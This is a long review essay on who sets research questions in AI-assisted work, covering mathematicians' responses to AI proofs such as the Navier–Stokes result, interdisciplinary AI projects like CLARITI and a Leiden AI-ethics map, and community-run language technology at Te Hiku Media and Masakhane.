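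Gowers (2026), a medallist who did not sign, gives one of the best illustrations of their point. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, he recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about eleven. He wrote down the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 and took the differences between neighbours, which are 7, 19, 37, 61. The differences between those are 12, 18, 24, and the differences between those are 6, 6. He found that taking repeated differences of any power eventually gives a constant. This did not prove Fermat's theorem, but it helped him understand the subject much better when he met it later at school.

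Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but thinks the letter gives too much authority to mathematicians who mainly want to understand and who solve problems along the way. Others, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as the means. He didn't want to tell a large part of the profession that its temperament was wrong. He disclosed that he has contacts at OpenAI and free access to some of its models, but says the company has never paid him.

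This is a reasonable worry about power inside the discipline. Twenty-five Fields medallists have far more standing than a lecturer at a small university, and a statement from them about the purpose of mathematics could influence what she feels able to propose. Juhász adds that mathematicians had long awarded prizes and space in their best journals to people who solved old problems. He says the view that such problems are only a proxy became popular once AI could solve them.

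Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections would seem less convincing over time. He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding has changed before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. In his view, mathematicians could study an AI's proof together in the same way.

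The declaration showed that opinion was moving. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier. Tao now described AI companies as racing to build powerful autonomous systems whether or not they were of value to society. In the same week, other mathematicians launched an Association for Human Mathematics.

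It is less clear what the signatories can do if the companies ignore them. Mathematicians can't withhold a published problem, because anyone may attempt it. They can refuse to advise companies, appear in their videos or work for them, but others will agree to do so. A few hours after receiving his Fields Medal in July, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety. Companies also need fewer experts to check a proof now that a computer can do most of the checking, though people still have to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the one mathematicians meant.

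### Hiring committees and partnerships

Universities control hiring and promotion, and the most practical proposals came from there. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) sets out their ten main recommendations.

They want the profession to stop placing most value on being the first to prove a result, especially when an AI tool could have produced the proof with little effort. Departments should instead give credit for a wider range of work, including:

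- asking new questions and opening new directions
- partial progress, even if an AI system later covers the same ground
- turning a correct but unreadable AI proof into mathematics that people can follow
- maintaining shared libraries of computer-checked proofs

Under these rules, Buckmaster and Alpöge would have lost less by being overtaken. Martínez-Zoroa's dissertation would count for more, and so would the weeks the pair had wanted to spend on a readable proof. Any department could adopt the rules without asking a company.

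The participants also suggest that, for now, departments might accept research statements that do not mention future plans. Mathematicians normally use this part of a job application to explain what they want to work on next. Presumably the plans could be out of date before the applicant started, and she might also prefer not to circulate them. The concession is sensible, but it is also a sign of how uncertain choosing a research question had become.

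The summit called for lasting partnerships between universities, industry and government, "guided by the mathematics community". It also asked that these partnerships put people, particularly trainees, at the centre, and that mathematicians keep some ways to contribute that don't depend on AI tools. To guide a partnership in practice, mathematicians would need specific rights in the contract, such as a vote on which problems to attempt or the power to delay an announcement.

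### Mathematics in the Genesis Mission

Governments could supply some of that bargaining power. The Genesis Mission is the US Department of Energy's programme for using AI in science. According to notes from a National Academies meeting, quoted in *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?* (Hofer, 2026), Japan joined "on condition that AI for math be included as a priority area". The notes report a speaker's account of the negotiations, so this is second-hand evidence. If it is correct, mathematics became a priority because a foreign government asked for it. Japan could insist because the United States wanted it as a partner, and American mathematicians had nothing comparable to offer.

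Hofer openly speculates about why anyone had to ask. In his experience, many engineers think they already know the mathematics they need. AI could strengthen this attitude, since officials who expect AI to do all the mathematics may see no reason to consult mathematicians about goals, and may invite them only later to check results, tidy data or maintain software. That would put mathematicians in the subordination-service mode, much like the social scientists in the crop-improvement programme.

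Hofer therefore opposes withdrawal, which he thinks has become fashionable. He argues that if mathematicians refuse to take part, companies and agencies will make the decisions without them. He wants learned societies to set standards and insist on a place in the discussions. This is good advice where the people who leave can easily be replaced, as was true of much problem-solving by late 2026. But a partner who has promised never to leave has little to bargain with, so the societies would probably do better to state the terms on which they would take part. Complete withdrawal would be hard even for people who wanted it, and Hofer himself disclosed that he had used Codex to draft parts of his essay.

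### Deciding what is worth doing

By December, AI had also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and some mathematicians were asking whether their field had a future. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) replied that they should ask what they want to happen instead of trying to predict what will happen.

Braverman argues that a theorem is important because people value it, since all true theorems are equally true and most have no direct practical use. For decades mathematicians could avoid discussing this, because solving a notoriously hard problem was obviously an achievement. Now that machines can produce proofs easily, mathematicians can no longer rely on difficulty to judge what is worth doing, so they have to decide openly. Critics may accuse them of moving the goalposts. Braverman says that moving them is part of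 the job, just as nobody would blame an appraiser for lowering the price of gold after someone discovered how to make it.

Braverman accepts that AI may well propose excellent questions and that mathematicians can use it to explore them, but he thinks it cannot decide what matters to people.

The Navier–Stokes case partly supports him, because mathematicians set the question. OpenAI, one of the world's richest AI companies, took it from a list that a mathematical institute had published in 2000 and spent millions of dollars answering it. But this influence came from a list that the public had long known about. If mathematicians decided that a clear explanation of an old theorem was worth more than another famous proof, their departments could reward it immediately, but a company that wants headlines would have no reason to follow until newspapers and investors agreed. Mathematicians' decisions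 about what to value therefore give them only indirect influence over what the largest computers are used for.

### Does it matter who chose the problem?

Juhász thinks much of this concern is misplaced. He argues that mathematics should aim to advance public knowledge and understanding, and that making the work rewarding for researchers is not a good enough reason to delay a discovery. Some people want to reserve certain problems for humans, or even to ban AI-assisted mathematics. He asks them to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure in weeks with AI but preferred to spend years on experiments because they would learn more that way.

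He replies to such people that if the problems don't matter to the public, it is hard to explain why the public should pay anyone to work on them, and if they do matter, excluding AI holds back something useful. He accepts that research needs trained people and that mathematicians must credit one another properly, but he treats competition as a separate matter and considers it normal. Mathematicians have always raced one another, and some have stolen ideas, so he is cautious about discussing his own unfinished projects.

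The argument works well against a ban. The race over Navier–Stokes also gave the public a result sooner than it would otherwise have had one. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem and believed they had a proof, still unverified, for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, but they had not solved the prize problem. The prize problem might have remained open for some time if OpenAI had not worked on it.

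The comparison with cancer is weaker. A patient dying this year needs the cure this year and doesn't care who found it. Quanta Magazine explains that the Navier–Stokes blow-up has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids consist of molecules. Waiting a few months for it would have harmed very few people. The race also did harm by Juhász's own standard, since he values AI proofs partly because people can read and study them, and it led Buckmaster to release a paper he was ashamed of.

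Most of the complaints in September were also not objections to using AI in mathematics. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used AI at every stage. Even someone who cares only about public knowledge has to ask which problems are worth several million dollars of compute. A company looking for a famous result may choose differently from a medical charity, a group of engineers or the mathematicians who know the field.

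## Projects that brought disciplines together to define the problem

An interdisciplinary team has to agree on which problem to study, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge could work separately from OpenAI. Often one partner has chosen the problem before the others join, as the breeders did in the crop-improvement programme. Technical researchers in AI safety and ethics report working with other disciplines less than their colleagues do, but a few teams have tried to define the problem together, and two of them kept a record of what happened.

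### A joint study of a misinformation detector

CLARITI was a British project that used machine learning to detect misinformation on social media. It was part of a national research centre for online safety at the University of Bristol, where two social scientists who study science and technology led the work on responsible innovation. They met the leaders of several of the centre's projects, and the two data scientists who ran CLARITI agreed to work with them. By then CLARITI had its funding, publication goals and main question, which was whether a program could tell misinformation from fact.

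The social scientists proposed that the team also ask what harm automatic detection might do and how to prevent it. In *‘We have opened a can of worms’* (2024), their account of the collaboration, they write that they deliberately left its methods and goals vague at first. The data scientists agreed to give their time without knowing what would come of it.

The four used collaborative ethnography, in which the people under study help plan the research, interpret what happens and write it up. The team met regularly for about eight months. The data scientists explained each step of their work, the social scientists wrote drafts about it, and the data scientists corrected and expanded the drafts.

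The resulting joint paper, *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, 2022), describes the choices behind the system. Its data consisted of about 13,000 claims assessed by 115 fact-checking organisations, plus more than 20 million related tweets. Fact-checkers use many labels, from "mostly true" to "pants on fire". The data scientists sorted these into "factual", "misinformation" and "other", and dropped the last group. They counted "half true" as misinformation. For example, a post might say that a new tax will cost every family £500, when only homeowners will pay it. If fact-checkers rated the post half true, the system would learn to classify it the same way as a claim that the moon landings were faked.

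About 95% of the claims were classified as misinformation, because fact-checkers spend much of their time on false claims. A program that called everything misinformation would therefore be right about 95% of the time but wrong about every true claim, so the data scientists reported a separate F1 score for each category instead of overall accuracy. They had also recognised some of the system's other weaknesses before the social scientists asked about them.

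The data scientists and social scientists disagreed more about whether a fact-checker's verdict should count as the truth. For most of 2020, Western media dismissed the claim that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory, and in 2021 fact-checkers changed their assessments. A system trained on the earlier verdicts would keep repeating them. The data scientists expected larger and more balanced datasets to reduce such problems, but the social scientists did not think more data would be enough. The team also discussed how social media companies earn money from attention, which false posts attract. That suggests a different research question, about what the companies choose to promote.

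The discussions had little effect on the system. The data scientists accepted that the problems were real but considered them outside the project's scope. Neither account mentions a label, an input or a measure of success that the team changed as a result. *‘We have opened a can of worms’* reports only one practical result, which is that the project published its data-collection code so that others could see how it had built the dataset. That is useful, though many data scientists publish their code anyway. Most of the recommendations are for future work. For example, the team wants researchers who publish such a system to state their assumptions, values and institutional ties.

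The title comes from one of the data scientists, who asked, "We have opened a can of worms, what do we do about this?" The question led the social scientists to ask whether critics should share responsibility for finding solutions.

The collaboration also suffered from bad timing. The first technical publications followed CLARITI's original schedule and did not mention the joint findings, which came out later at an interdisciplinary conference and in a social science journal. An engineer who uses the dataset to build a similar system could easily miss the criticism. The social scientists, who led the joint study and chose its theories, worried about imposing their views on their co-authors. The data scientists therefore controlled the system, while the social scientists controlled the critique.

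### A question that changed four times

In the second project, the research question itself changed. Moats, Holtrop and colleagues (2025), in *Making problems*, describe how it began in spring 2020, when the sociologist David Moats won a small Dutch grant to visit Ludo Waltman and Nees Jan van Eck at Leiden University. Waltman and van Eck specialise in scientometrics, which studies science by counting things such as publications and citations. Waltman suggested AI ethics as a topic. Moats then drafted the first version of the problem, which was that collaborations on AI might be leaving some disciplines out, and that publication data might reveal this. Others joined them, including an anthropologist and a philosopher of technology. The question then changed after each of four disagreements:

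| What people disagreed about | The question afterwards |
|---|---|
| Whether interdisciplinary work has to mean direct collaboration | What forms does interdisciplinary work take in AI ethics? |
| Which papers belong to AI ethics | How can a map of the field respect each discipline's idea of it? |
| What makes a good map | Could a map get the disciplines talking to one another? |
| Whether the maps were fair, and whether key terms need agreed definitions | What kind of map leads to a useful conversation? |

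The second disagreement arose because a search for papers from 2000 to 2019 that contained "artificial intelligence" and a word starting with "ethic" found only 1,287. A method based on citations found 1,743, but Moats thought these showed too few kinds of contact between disciplines. In the end the team gave 34 terms between one and five points each, and kept papers with at least five points for AI and five for ethics. A paper that mentioned "machine learning" (4), "algorithm" (3), "fairness" (4) and "privacy" (2) scored 7 for AI and 6 for ethics, so the team included it even if it never used the words "artificial intelligence" or "ethics". This search found 5,455 papers, but many hardly discussed ethics, and often mentioned only ethical approval for a study of human participants.

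The third began when Moats admitted he couldn't make a map that "works", and Waltman asked what he meant by that. Moats had previously studied arguments on social media and wanted the map to show opposing camps. Waltman joked that he seemed to be looking for controversy, and the anthropologist, Tjitske Holtrop, asked whether Waltman was looking for harmony. Holtrop could not tell the different types of map apart and would not normally have attended a technical meeting. Moats and colleagues now recommend inviting everyone to every discussion.

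In the last stage, the team showed its maps to two focus groups of five to seven people who worked on AI ethics. Participants complained that the maps left things out, such as research on sustainability. One participant said a social scientist had ended a discussion by refusing to define key terms. A social scientist in the group was annoyed and replied that unclear terms can be productive. The team was disappointed at first, but after listening to the recordings, it decided it wanted to encourage this sort of exchange.

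The social scientists in this project could change almost anything, including its aim. One of them had won the grant and drafted the initial problem, and the members disputed one another's assumptions, much as in the agonistic-antagonistic mode. But the team only mapped research about AI and didn't build an AI system, so no customer was waiting and no engineer had to discard months of work when the question changed.

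The project also took more than five years, from its start to the acceptance of its article. The members mostly worked on it part-time, with no deadlines, as what they call a "passion project". They submitted the article in June 2023, and the journal accepted it in October 2025. The journal may have caused some of the delay, but a doctoral student with four years of funding could not work this way.

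Moats and colleagues conclude that disagreements between disciplines can produce new questions, and that funders should not try to settle these disagreements in advance by asking for shared definitions. Funders should also accept that a project may end up working on a different problem from the one in its application. Nowotny (2025), in *Bringing back friction*, takes a similar view of work between AI and the humanities, but warns that too much friction causes havoc.

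The evidence for this is suggestive at best. At the end of the project, each member listed the moments when it had changed direction, and together they traced each change to a disagreement. They were testing a philosopher's theory that new problems arise from such disagreements, so they knew what they were looking for. A fairer test would also have listed the disagreements that didn't change the project's direction.

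A new question may also be no better than the old one. Moats and colleagues give the example of a project to improve access to government services that becomes a project to increase clicks on a web page. Such changes often go unnoticed. In their own project, the members noticed each change and could have objected, while the nurses in the clinic example had much less chance to do so.

### Starting with the group

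Since 2023, a working group of 16 researchers in Australia has explored how to bring the humanities and the social and economic sciences into AI development. In *Four Compelling Reasons to Urgently Integrate AI Development With Humanities*, Chadès, McGrath and colleagues (2025) present the group's case that doing so would make AI projects more legitimate in the public's eyes, more credible and more likely to have a meaningful impact, and would give researchers on both sides new skills.

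A project could get some of these benefits without letting anyone change its question. For example, a company that hires a sociologist to gain public trust in its product may only need to list her name on its website. Impact is a better reason to define the problem together, because a tool that answers the wrong question is unlikely to do much good.

The group's second paper, *Lessons from the Edges of Interdisciplinarity* (Carter, Stone-Jovicich and colleagues, 2025), discusses the activities the group designed to get its members working together and draws conclusions about what such a group needs, according to Douglas, one of its authors. Forming the group before setting the question avoids the problem at CLARITI, where the social scientists joined after the question was set. But the members were assessing activities they had designed and taken part in.

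### Patients' questions in health research

Inviting everyone to every meeting is much harder in a large consortium. *Investigating Collaborative Data Practices* (Henkin, Remfry and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 13 members of three British consortia developing AI to help people with several long-term illnesses. Each consortium employed 20 to 30 researchers, many of them part-time. The interviewees were six data scientists, three clinicians, an epidemiologist, a statistician and two coordinators of patient involvement. A later paper in *PLOS ONE*, *We’ll have to see how it works* (2026), analyses the same interviews, so it is not independent evidence.

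The public funder, the National Institute for Health and Care Research, required the consortia to combine disciplines and involve patients, whom they paid by the hour. According to one coordinator, patients at one meeting talked mostly about quality of life. The medical records did not measure it directly, so the researcher had to look for a proxy, something in the records that tends to vary with it. Proxies can mislead, since a patient who sees the doctor less often, for example, may be feeling better or may have given up asking for help.

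These patients had a role in the project that social media users did not have in CLARITI. But the funding programme was called Artificial Intelligence for Multiple Long-Term Conditions, so the decision to use AI came before any of the meetings. A patient could say that longer appointments would help more than a prediction, but the consortium was funded to work on AI.

Rules on data made it harder for the disciplines to work together. To protect patients' privacy, some records stayed on secure computer systems that only approved people could use. Clinicians are especially useful for explaining odd records, but data scientists could not show them the real ones without approval and sometimes had to invent dummy records instead. Some data providers did not let two approved people share a screen by video, so the two had to sit in the same room. Computing power was also scarce. One data scientist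 said that a secure system had two graphics processors for about 50 projects, and that their team alone could have used four.

The disciplines also had different ideas of good research. The statistician wanted to choose one analysis in advance and stick to it, while a data scientist might try 15 slightly different ways of grouping patients and present them all. The epidemiologist had asked from the beginning for the analysis to control for confounding, where a hidden third factor makes two things look connected, and was still hoping for this when interviewed. One clinician made suggestions but was "aware that people will take different approaches".

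Clinicians did influence the work, telling data scientists when a model described something that never happens in practice or missed a common case. According to these interviews, though, they mostly helped to interpret the data and correct the models. The coordinators spent a lot of time turning technical results into something patients could discuss, and Henkin and colleagues found that researchers were fairly unaware of how much work this took.

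The consortia were in their first full year, and some had only just received their data, so patients may have gained more influence later. The researchers interviewed no patients, so everything they report about patients' wishes comes from staff.

### Declining to be studied

*Doing things otherwise* (Shah, 2025) argues that bringing in more disciplines to give people such as patients or social media users more say can repeat the exclusions it is meant to correct. Shah, a professor of media, advises the Feminist Internet Research Network, which funds and supports research on how technology contributes to violence against women and LGBTQ people. At one of its meetings, participants were discussing the need for more interdisciplinary research on AI when a sex worker turned organiser from Latin America lost patience and said, "I do not want you to study me anymore." She said that researchers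 in her region had called for diverse voices but had still treated sex workers as people who knew nothing themselves.

Shah argues that universities and funders decide which disciplines count, usually putting technical ones first, and that they invite people harmed by AI to inform a project but rarely let them change it. In Shah's view, adding a second or third academic discipline changes the mix of experts but not this relationship. Shah also argues that women often do the work of translating between groups and building trust, and get little credit for it. On this account, a collaboration can look more inclusive while the same people keep control of the research question.

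He suggests starting from what he calls liveability, the conditions that people need to thrive, and choosing disciplines afterwards. This can change the research question. Researchers who find that a dataset leaves out queer people usually ask how to collect more data about them, but some people whose families or governments persecute them might prefer that nobody collect it. One of the network's partners worked with such people on "maps of aspiration", which traced routes to places, online and offline, where they could feel safe. Another partner, which runs a helpline for victims of domestic abuse, built a small chatbot from a carefully chosen set of materials and did not try to serve everyone with it.

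The objection applies to all the projects above, though not equally. CLARITI's team included nobody whose posts a platform had wrongly removed. The Leiden focus groups brought in a doctor and a criminologist, but still consisted of experts. The health consortia did better by paying patients to take part, but the available records still limited what the patients could ask for.

Shah offers less evidence for his alternative than for his criticism. He prefers not to speak for the network's partners, so he describes their projects only briefly and does not report whether they worked better than ordinary ones. He calls liveability a speculative method, and he discloses that the network has paid him as an adviser. He also accepts that some interdisciplinary work, particularly in feminist research, already avoids the faults he describes.

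Refusal also has limits, as Hofer warned mathematicians. The organiser can stop a researcher who needs to interview her more easily than she can stop a company that already has her photographs and messages.

### What an independent test would need

Participants wrote most of these accounts, so they could include details an outside observer might have missed, such as the significance of a joke about harmony. The CLARITI account is believable partly because the participants admit how little changed. But people who have spent months on a collaboration want it to have been worthwhile, and they can get a publication out of describing what they learned. Co-authors also have to keep working together, so they may leave out the worst arguments. The collaborators at CLARITI and Leiden were unusually willing, so their experience is a poor guide to what happens when a social scientist joins a team that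 doesn't want one.

A funder with money for 40 AI projects could run a proper test:

1. Before the disciplines meet, each AI team writes down its question, with the input, the output and the measure of success.
2. The funder randomly gives half the teams three months to reconsider the question with social scientists and the people the project is meant to help. These partners must be able to reject the original question.
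3. The other teams get the same time and money to reconsider it alone. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the extra three months.
4. Outside observers attend meetings in both groups and record which proposals fail as well as which succeed.
5. People who have the problem, but took no part in the projects, compare the questions from before and after without knowing which group each team was in.
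6. Two years later, someone independent checks what the teams built, whether anyone uses it and whether it helps.

The fifth step matters because the teams are poor judges of their own questions. The sixth would catch questions that sounded excellent but nobody could answer. Forty projects would be enough to detect only a large difference, and the judges might disagree about what a good question is. The funder would also have to let teams spend the money on the new question, since some might decide that their problem needed interviews or a bus route instead of AI.

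## Language communities that control their own data and research

The organiser who told researchers to stop studying her could refuse their project, but that did not give her a research project of her own. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, and Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, run their own research on their own languages. Masakhane's policy is to publish almost everything it makes, including data, while Te Hiku publishes very little.

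### A radio station that needed transcripts

Te Hiku belongs to five tribes and has broadcast since 1990 from Kaitaia, a poor rural town in the far north. It exists to revive te reo Māori, the Māori language. An 1867 law required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and some schools beat children for speaking te reo. According to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), the share of Māori who spoke it later fell from 90% to 12% within a generation.

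Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) explains how a radio station came to build AI. In May 2013 elders and other native speakers met and passed two resolutions that led the station to pursue digital innovation. It digitised thousands of hours of recordings and began publishing interviews with elders alongside transcripts for learners. Transcribing was slow, and few people knew the language well enough to do it, so Te Hiku decided to build a speech recogniser, a program that turns speech into text.

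In the clinic example, the research question changed to suit the AI team's grant and data. Te Hiku instead started with a task, found that people could not do it fast enough, and then looked for a tool. With enough skilled transcribers, it might never have used AI.

To train the program, Te Hiku needed recordings with matching text, which it lacked. Many learners can read te reo aloud better than they can transcribe it, so the station asked people to record themselves reading prepared sentences. It offered $5,000 to the group that sent in the most recordings, and contacted every Māori group it could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams. In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours. Te Hiku used them to adapt an open-source model from the Mozilla Foundation, and its first recogniser was 86% accurate. *Maori text to speech model spurns big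 techs values* (2026) reports that a later version was 92% accurate for te reo and 82% for speech that mixes te reo and English.

One contributor said people took part because the station, Te Hiku, promised to look after their audio while they still owned it. The non-profits in AI for social good projects had this kind of trust too, but at the start they let an outside AI team rely on that trust, whereas Te Hiku's AI team worked for the station.

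### Why the station kept its recordings

Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona, who run Te Hiku, did not want to put the archive on Facebook or YouTube. Google's terms, for example, let the company create new works from uploads, and Te Hiku notes that this could include training AI that Google then sells. The station built its own website for the recordings instead.

Companies later began working with Māori speakers to get recordings. Duolingo, which makes language-learning apps, wanted to build tools it could market to Māori. Mahelona responded, "It's just like taking our land and selling it back to us."

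The argument for keeping control of the data is practical as well as historical. A company that wants te reo on its devices has a reason to negotiate with Te Hiku only as long as Te Hiku has something the company lacks. But a popular app might teach te reo to more people than a station in Kaitaia can reach. Jones and Mahelona know this, and expect to have to work with large technology companies eventually if people are to speak te reo to their phones, but they want to settle the terms first.

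### What the guardianship licence allows

The radio station Te Hiku wrote a data licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. It describes itself as the guardian of the recordings it holds, not their owner. It makes decisions about them according to Māori customs, and any benefit has to go back to the people the data came from.

The details vary by product. Te Hiku lets outside developers use its speech tools over the internet without giving them the recordings or the models. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, writes that developers must first sign a legally binding agreement not to use the tools for:

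- surveillance or tracking
- building collections of Māori text or speech
- mining Māori data
- anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should control Māori data.

A school could presumably use the tools to caption its assemblies, but a company could not use them to transcribe thousands of Māori videos and train a competing product on the transcripts.

Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, people who send recordings to these tools remain the guardians of those recordings and decide whether Te Hiku may use them to improve its services. The terms for Rongo, a pronunciation app, are less generous, because they make Te Hiku Media the guardian of whatever users share and allow it to use that material to improve its models. Many technology companies have a similar clause. A learner who accepts it from Te Hiku is relying more on the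 station's values and the five tribes it answers to than on the wording.

The licence is also legally weak because a contract binds only those who sign it. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective rights. As of 2022, only Te Hiku had used the licence, though Mozilla was exploring something similar for Common Voice, its public collection of donated speech.

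### Changing the measure of success

AI companies often test speech recognition with FLEURS, a benchmark of sentences taken from Wikipedia and translated into about a hundred languages. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues assessed its Māori portion as they would a student's work. The recordings had only four speakers, two of whom pronounced the language poorly. The translator had used a word for physical or emotional weight to describe heavy traffic. The sentences mentioned Māori people four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago.

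Te Hiku made its own speech benchmark in 2024, with 37 speakers. The part it considers most important uses four native speakers born before 1930, who grew up in homes with little English. As Te Hiku's speech recogniser improved on these voices, it got worse on the FLEURS benchmark. A team that had accepted FLEURS as its measure of success would probably have discarded the improvement.

The station's language specialists can also hold back a new version. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes one that made fewer errors overall but no longer handled a feature of far-northern speech. Many speakers there pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakamua* ("forward") sounds like "hakamua". The new version sometimes wrote "haka mua", which means nothing. The team suspected that adding 930 hours of English had caused this, because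 English usually spells an "h" sound with the letter h. It did not release the version until the specialists were satisfied. They were willing to overlook a different error because it left the sentences grammatical.

The doctors and recruiters in earlier cases could correct a system, but few could have stopped its release if its score had gone up. At Te Hiku, which exists to serve the language, two or three specialists review each version alongside three or four engineers.

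### How Masakhane chooses its work

African researchers had a different problem, because hardly any of them were in the field. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) reports that only five of the 2,695 institutional affiliations at the five main language technology conferences in 2018 were African. Masakhane started in 2019 at a machine learning school, the Deep Learning Indaba, and within about a year had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries.

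Nobody needs a degree to join the network, and members do not have fixed roles. Someone who wants to translate teaching materials can learn from its tutorials how to train a translation program. Researchers from abroad may join too. They teach technical skills, and African members introduce them to the languages and their speakers. Members vote on meeting agendas and publish the notes so that people who miss a week can keep up.

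The network treats credit as shared. *Masakhane* (2020), an early paper, lists its authors in random order to protest the status researchers attach to author order. The symbol ∀, which means "for all" in logic, comes first and represents the whole community. The participatory study's author list also begins with ∀, then names more than 40 people, one of whom worked at South Africa's parliament. More than ten members went on to publish work of their own, which matters for a beginner's career because a hiring committee may not know how to judge the contribution of someone listed thirtieth.

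### The 2020 translation study

Masakhane's study tested whether the people who need translation could do the research themselves. Thirty-three members picked the languages they cared about and contributed 46 benchmarks for them. The benchmarks cover 39 African languages, and most measure translation from English.

Members also decided what data to collect. A group of Nigerians translated their own writing, including undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian member met with Damara speakers to record phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. Damara has about 200,000 speakers and had no Wikipedia articles, so a company seems unlikely to have chosen it.

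Most of the training text came from a collection made for missionary purposes, and the standard test used the same collection. To test the programs on other subjects, eleven volunteers corrected 707 translations in ten days, some of them from a survey about COVID-19. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the program's words match a reference translation. For the survey, the reference was the program's own translation after a volunteer corrected it.

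| Language | Training examples | Score on the religious text | Score on the COVID-19 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 0.3 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.1 | 15.4 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 |
| Shona | 712,455 | 30.8 | 31.3 |

Comparing a program's translations with corrected versions of them should inflate its score, so the low Dendi score means the volunteer rewrote almost everything. A developer who couldn't read Dendi would have seen only the figure of 22.3. The Yoruba score may be partly due to a lenient volunteer, since two people who corrected the same Hausa translations agreed only modestly.

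The study shows that such a network can produce benchmarks for languages that others had ignored. It does not show that members chose better questions than an outside team would have, because there was no outside team for comparison. Nekoto and colleagues also report that 86.5% of respondents to a voluntary survey (32 of 37) said the network had helped them find mentors or collaborators, but the respondents were a small part of the membership. The founders had already settled on translation. Members could choose which language to work on, such as Damara rather than Yoruba, but someone who thought farmers needed a spoken weather service more than translated text would have had to persuade the others first.

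The network moved on to other tasks. In 2021 members released MasakhaNER, a dataset for finding the names of people, places and organisations in African-language text. It covered ten languages, and a 2022 version covered twenty.

### CARE and open data

The CARE principles make clear how the two groups' policies differ. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the principles in 2019 as a guide to handling data about Indigenous peoples.

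| Principle | What it asks of anyone who uses the data | How Te Hiku applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Use the data in ways that help the community it came from | Puts any benefit back into reviving te reo |
| Authority to control | Let the community decide who may use the data and how | Makes outside developers sign an agreement |
| Responsibility | Answer to the community, build its skills and respect its language | Offers internships to Māori data scientists |
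| Ethics | Weigh harms and benefits by the community's values, including in future uses | Keeps restricted knowledge for those entitled to it |

Anyone may use, change and share open data for any purpose. Under the FAIR principles, which scientists and publishers proposed in 2016, data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data) and reusable. Data can satisfy FAIR without being open, provided the conditions of access are clear.

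In some of Te Hiku's archive recordings, elders talk about forgotten plants that people used to relieve pain. FAIR would call for a good description of each recording and a standard file format. If a recording were open, a drug company could download it and look for a product. Under CARE, the company would need the community's agreement, and the community would expect a share of the benefit.

Communities can control their data and still let others use it. Kukutai describes digital labels that communities attach to research data, including one that marks it as open to commercial use. Three tribes have put such labels on a national database of plants, fungi and microbes. A researcher in the Cook Islands, working from te reo data, trained a speech recogniser for a related language to about 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of new recordings.

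Masakhane satisfies collective benefit and responsibility well, but it gives up much of its authority to control when it publishes a dataset.

### The case for open data

Supporters of open data have good reasons for accepting that loss. *Lanfrica* (2020), a project to catalogue research on African languages, used surveys and interviews to argue that the lack of a public record was a major obstacle to reproducing and comparing results. For instance, a student who wants to translate Fon into French may spend months repeating work that someone else finished but never shared.

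A rule that outsiders must ask a language community for permission also requires someone who can give it on the community's behalf. Te Hiku answers to five tribes with recognised representatives. Igbo has about 27 million speakers and no equivalent body, so a researcher who wanted to follow the rule would have nobody to ask.

Te Hiku relies on openness, having built its first recogniser on Mozilla's code and a later one with a toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA, but it does not offer the same openness in return. Outsiders can't download its benchmark, so they can't check the station's report that its error rate fell from 27% to 10%, though Te Hiku says it works with other teams who ask. Keeping the benchmark private does have one technical advantage, since companies can't train on it.

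The station replies that open data most helps those who already have money and computers. A Māori student and OpenAI may both download a free dataset, but only OpenAI can train a very large model on it the same week. This is true, but the student still benefits from the dataset, and she would lose that benefit if she were not allowed to see it.

The two positions conflict less if the rules depend on the material. Publishing a word list or a set of translated news articles harms few people. Publishing a grandmother's account of her childhood is riskier, and her family can't take it back once it is online. Legal scholars at the University of Pretoria have tried another compromise, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, under which users in developing countries get easy terms and those in rich countries are expected to share benefits.

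### Who pays

Neither group is financially independent. In Masakhane's 2020 study, members trained their programs on Colab, a Google service that provides computing power online, and a Google grant paid for the languages with larger datasets. The Lacuna Fund, which Google's charitable arm helped found, supported the second MasakhaNER. In 2025 Google announced $3 million for Masakhane's language hub to support work on more than 40 African languages.

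Members chose the languages in the study, so Google's help did not set the research question the way the three-month grants did for non-profits. It did limit the scale of the work, because members could train only models that would run on the available machines. A network that relies on one company's grants may also hesitate to compare that company's translations with a rival's, or to adopt a licence the company dislikes.

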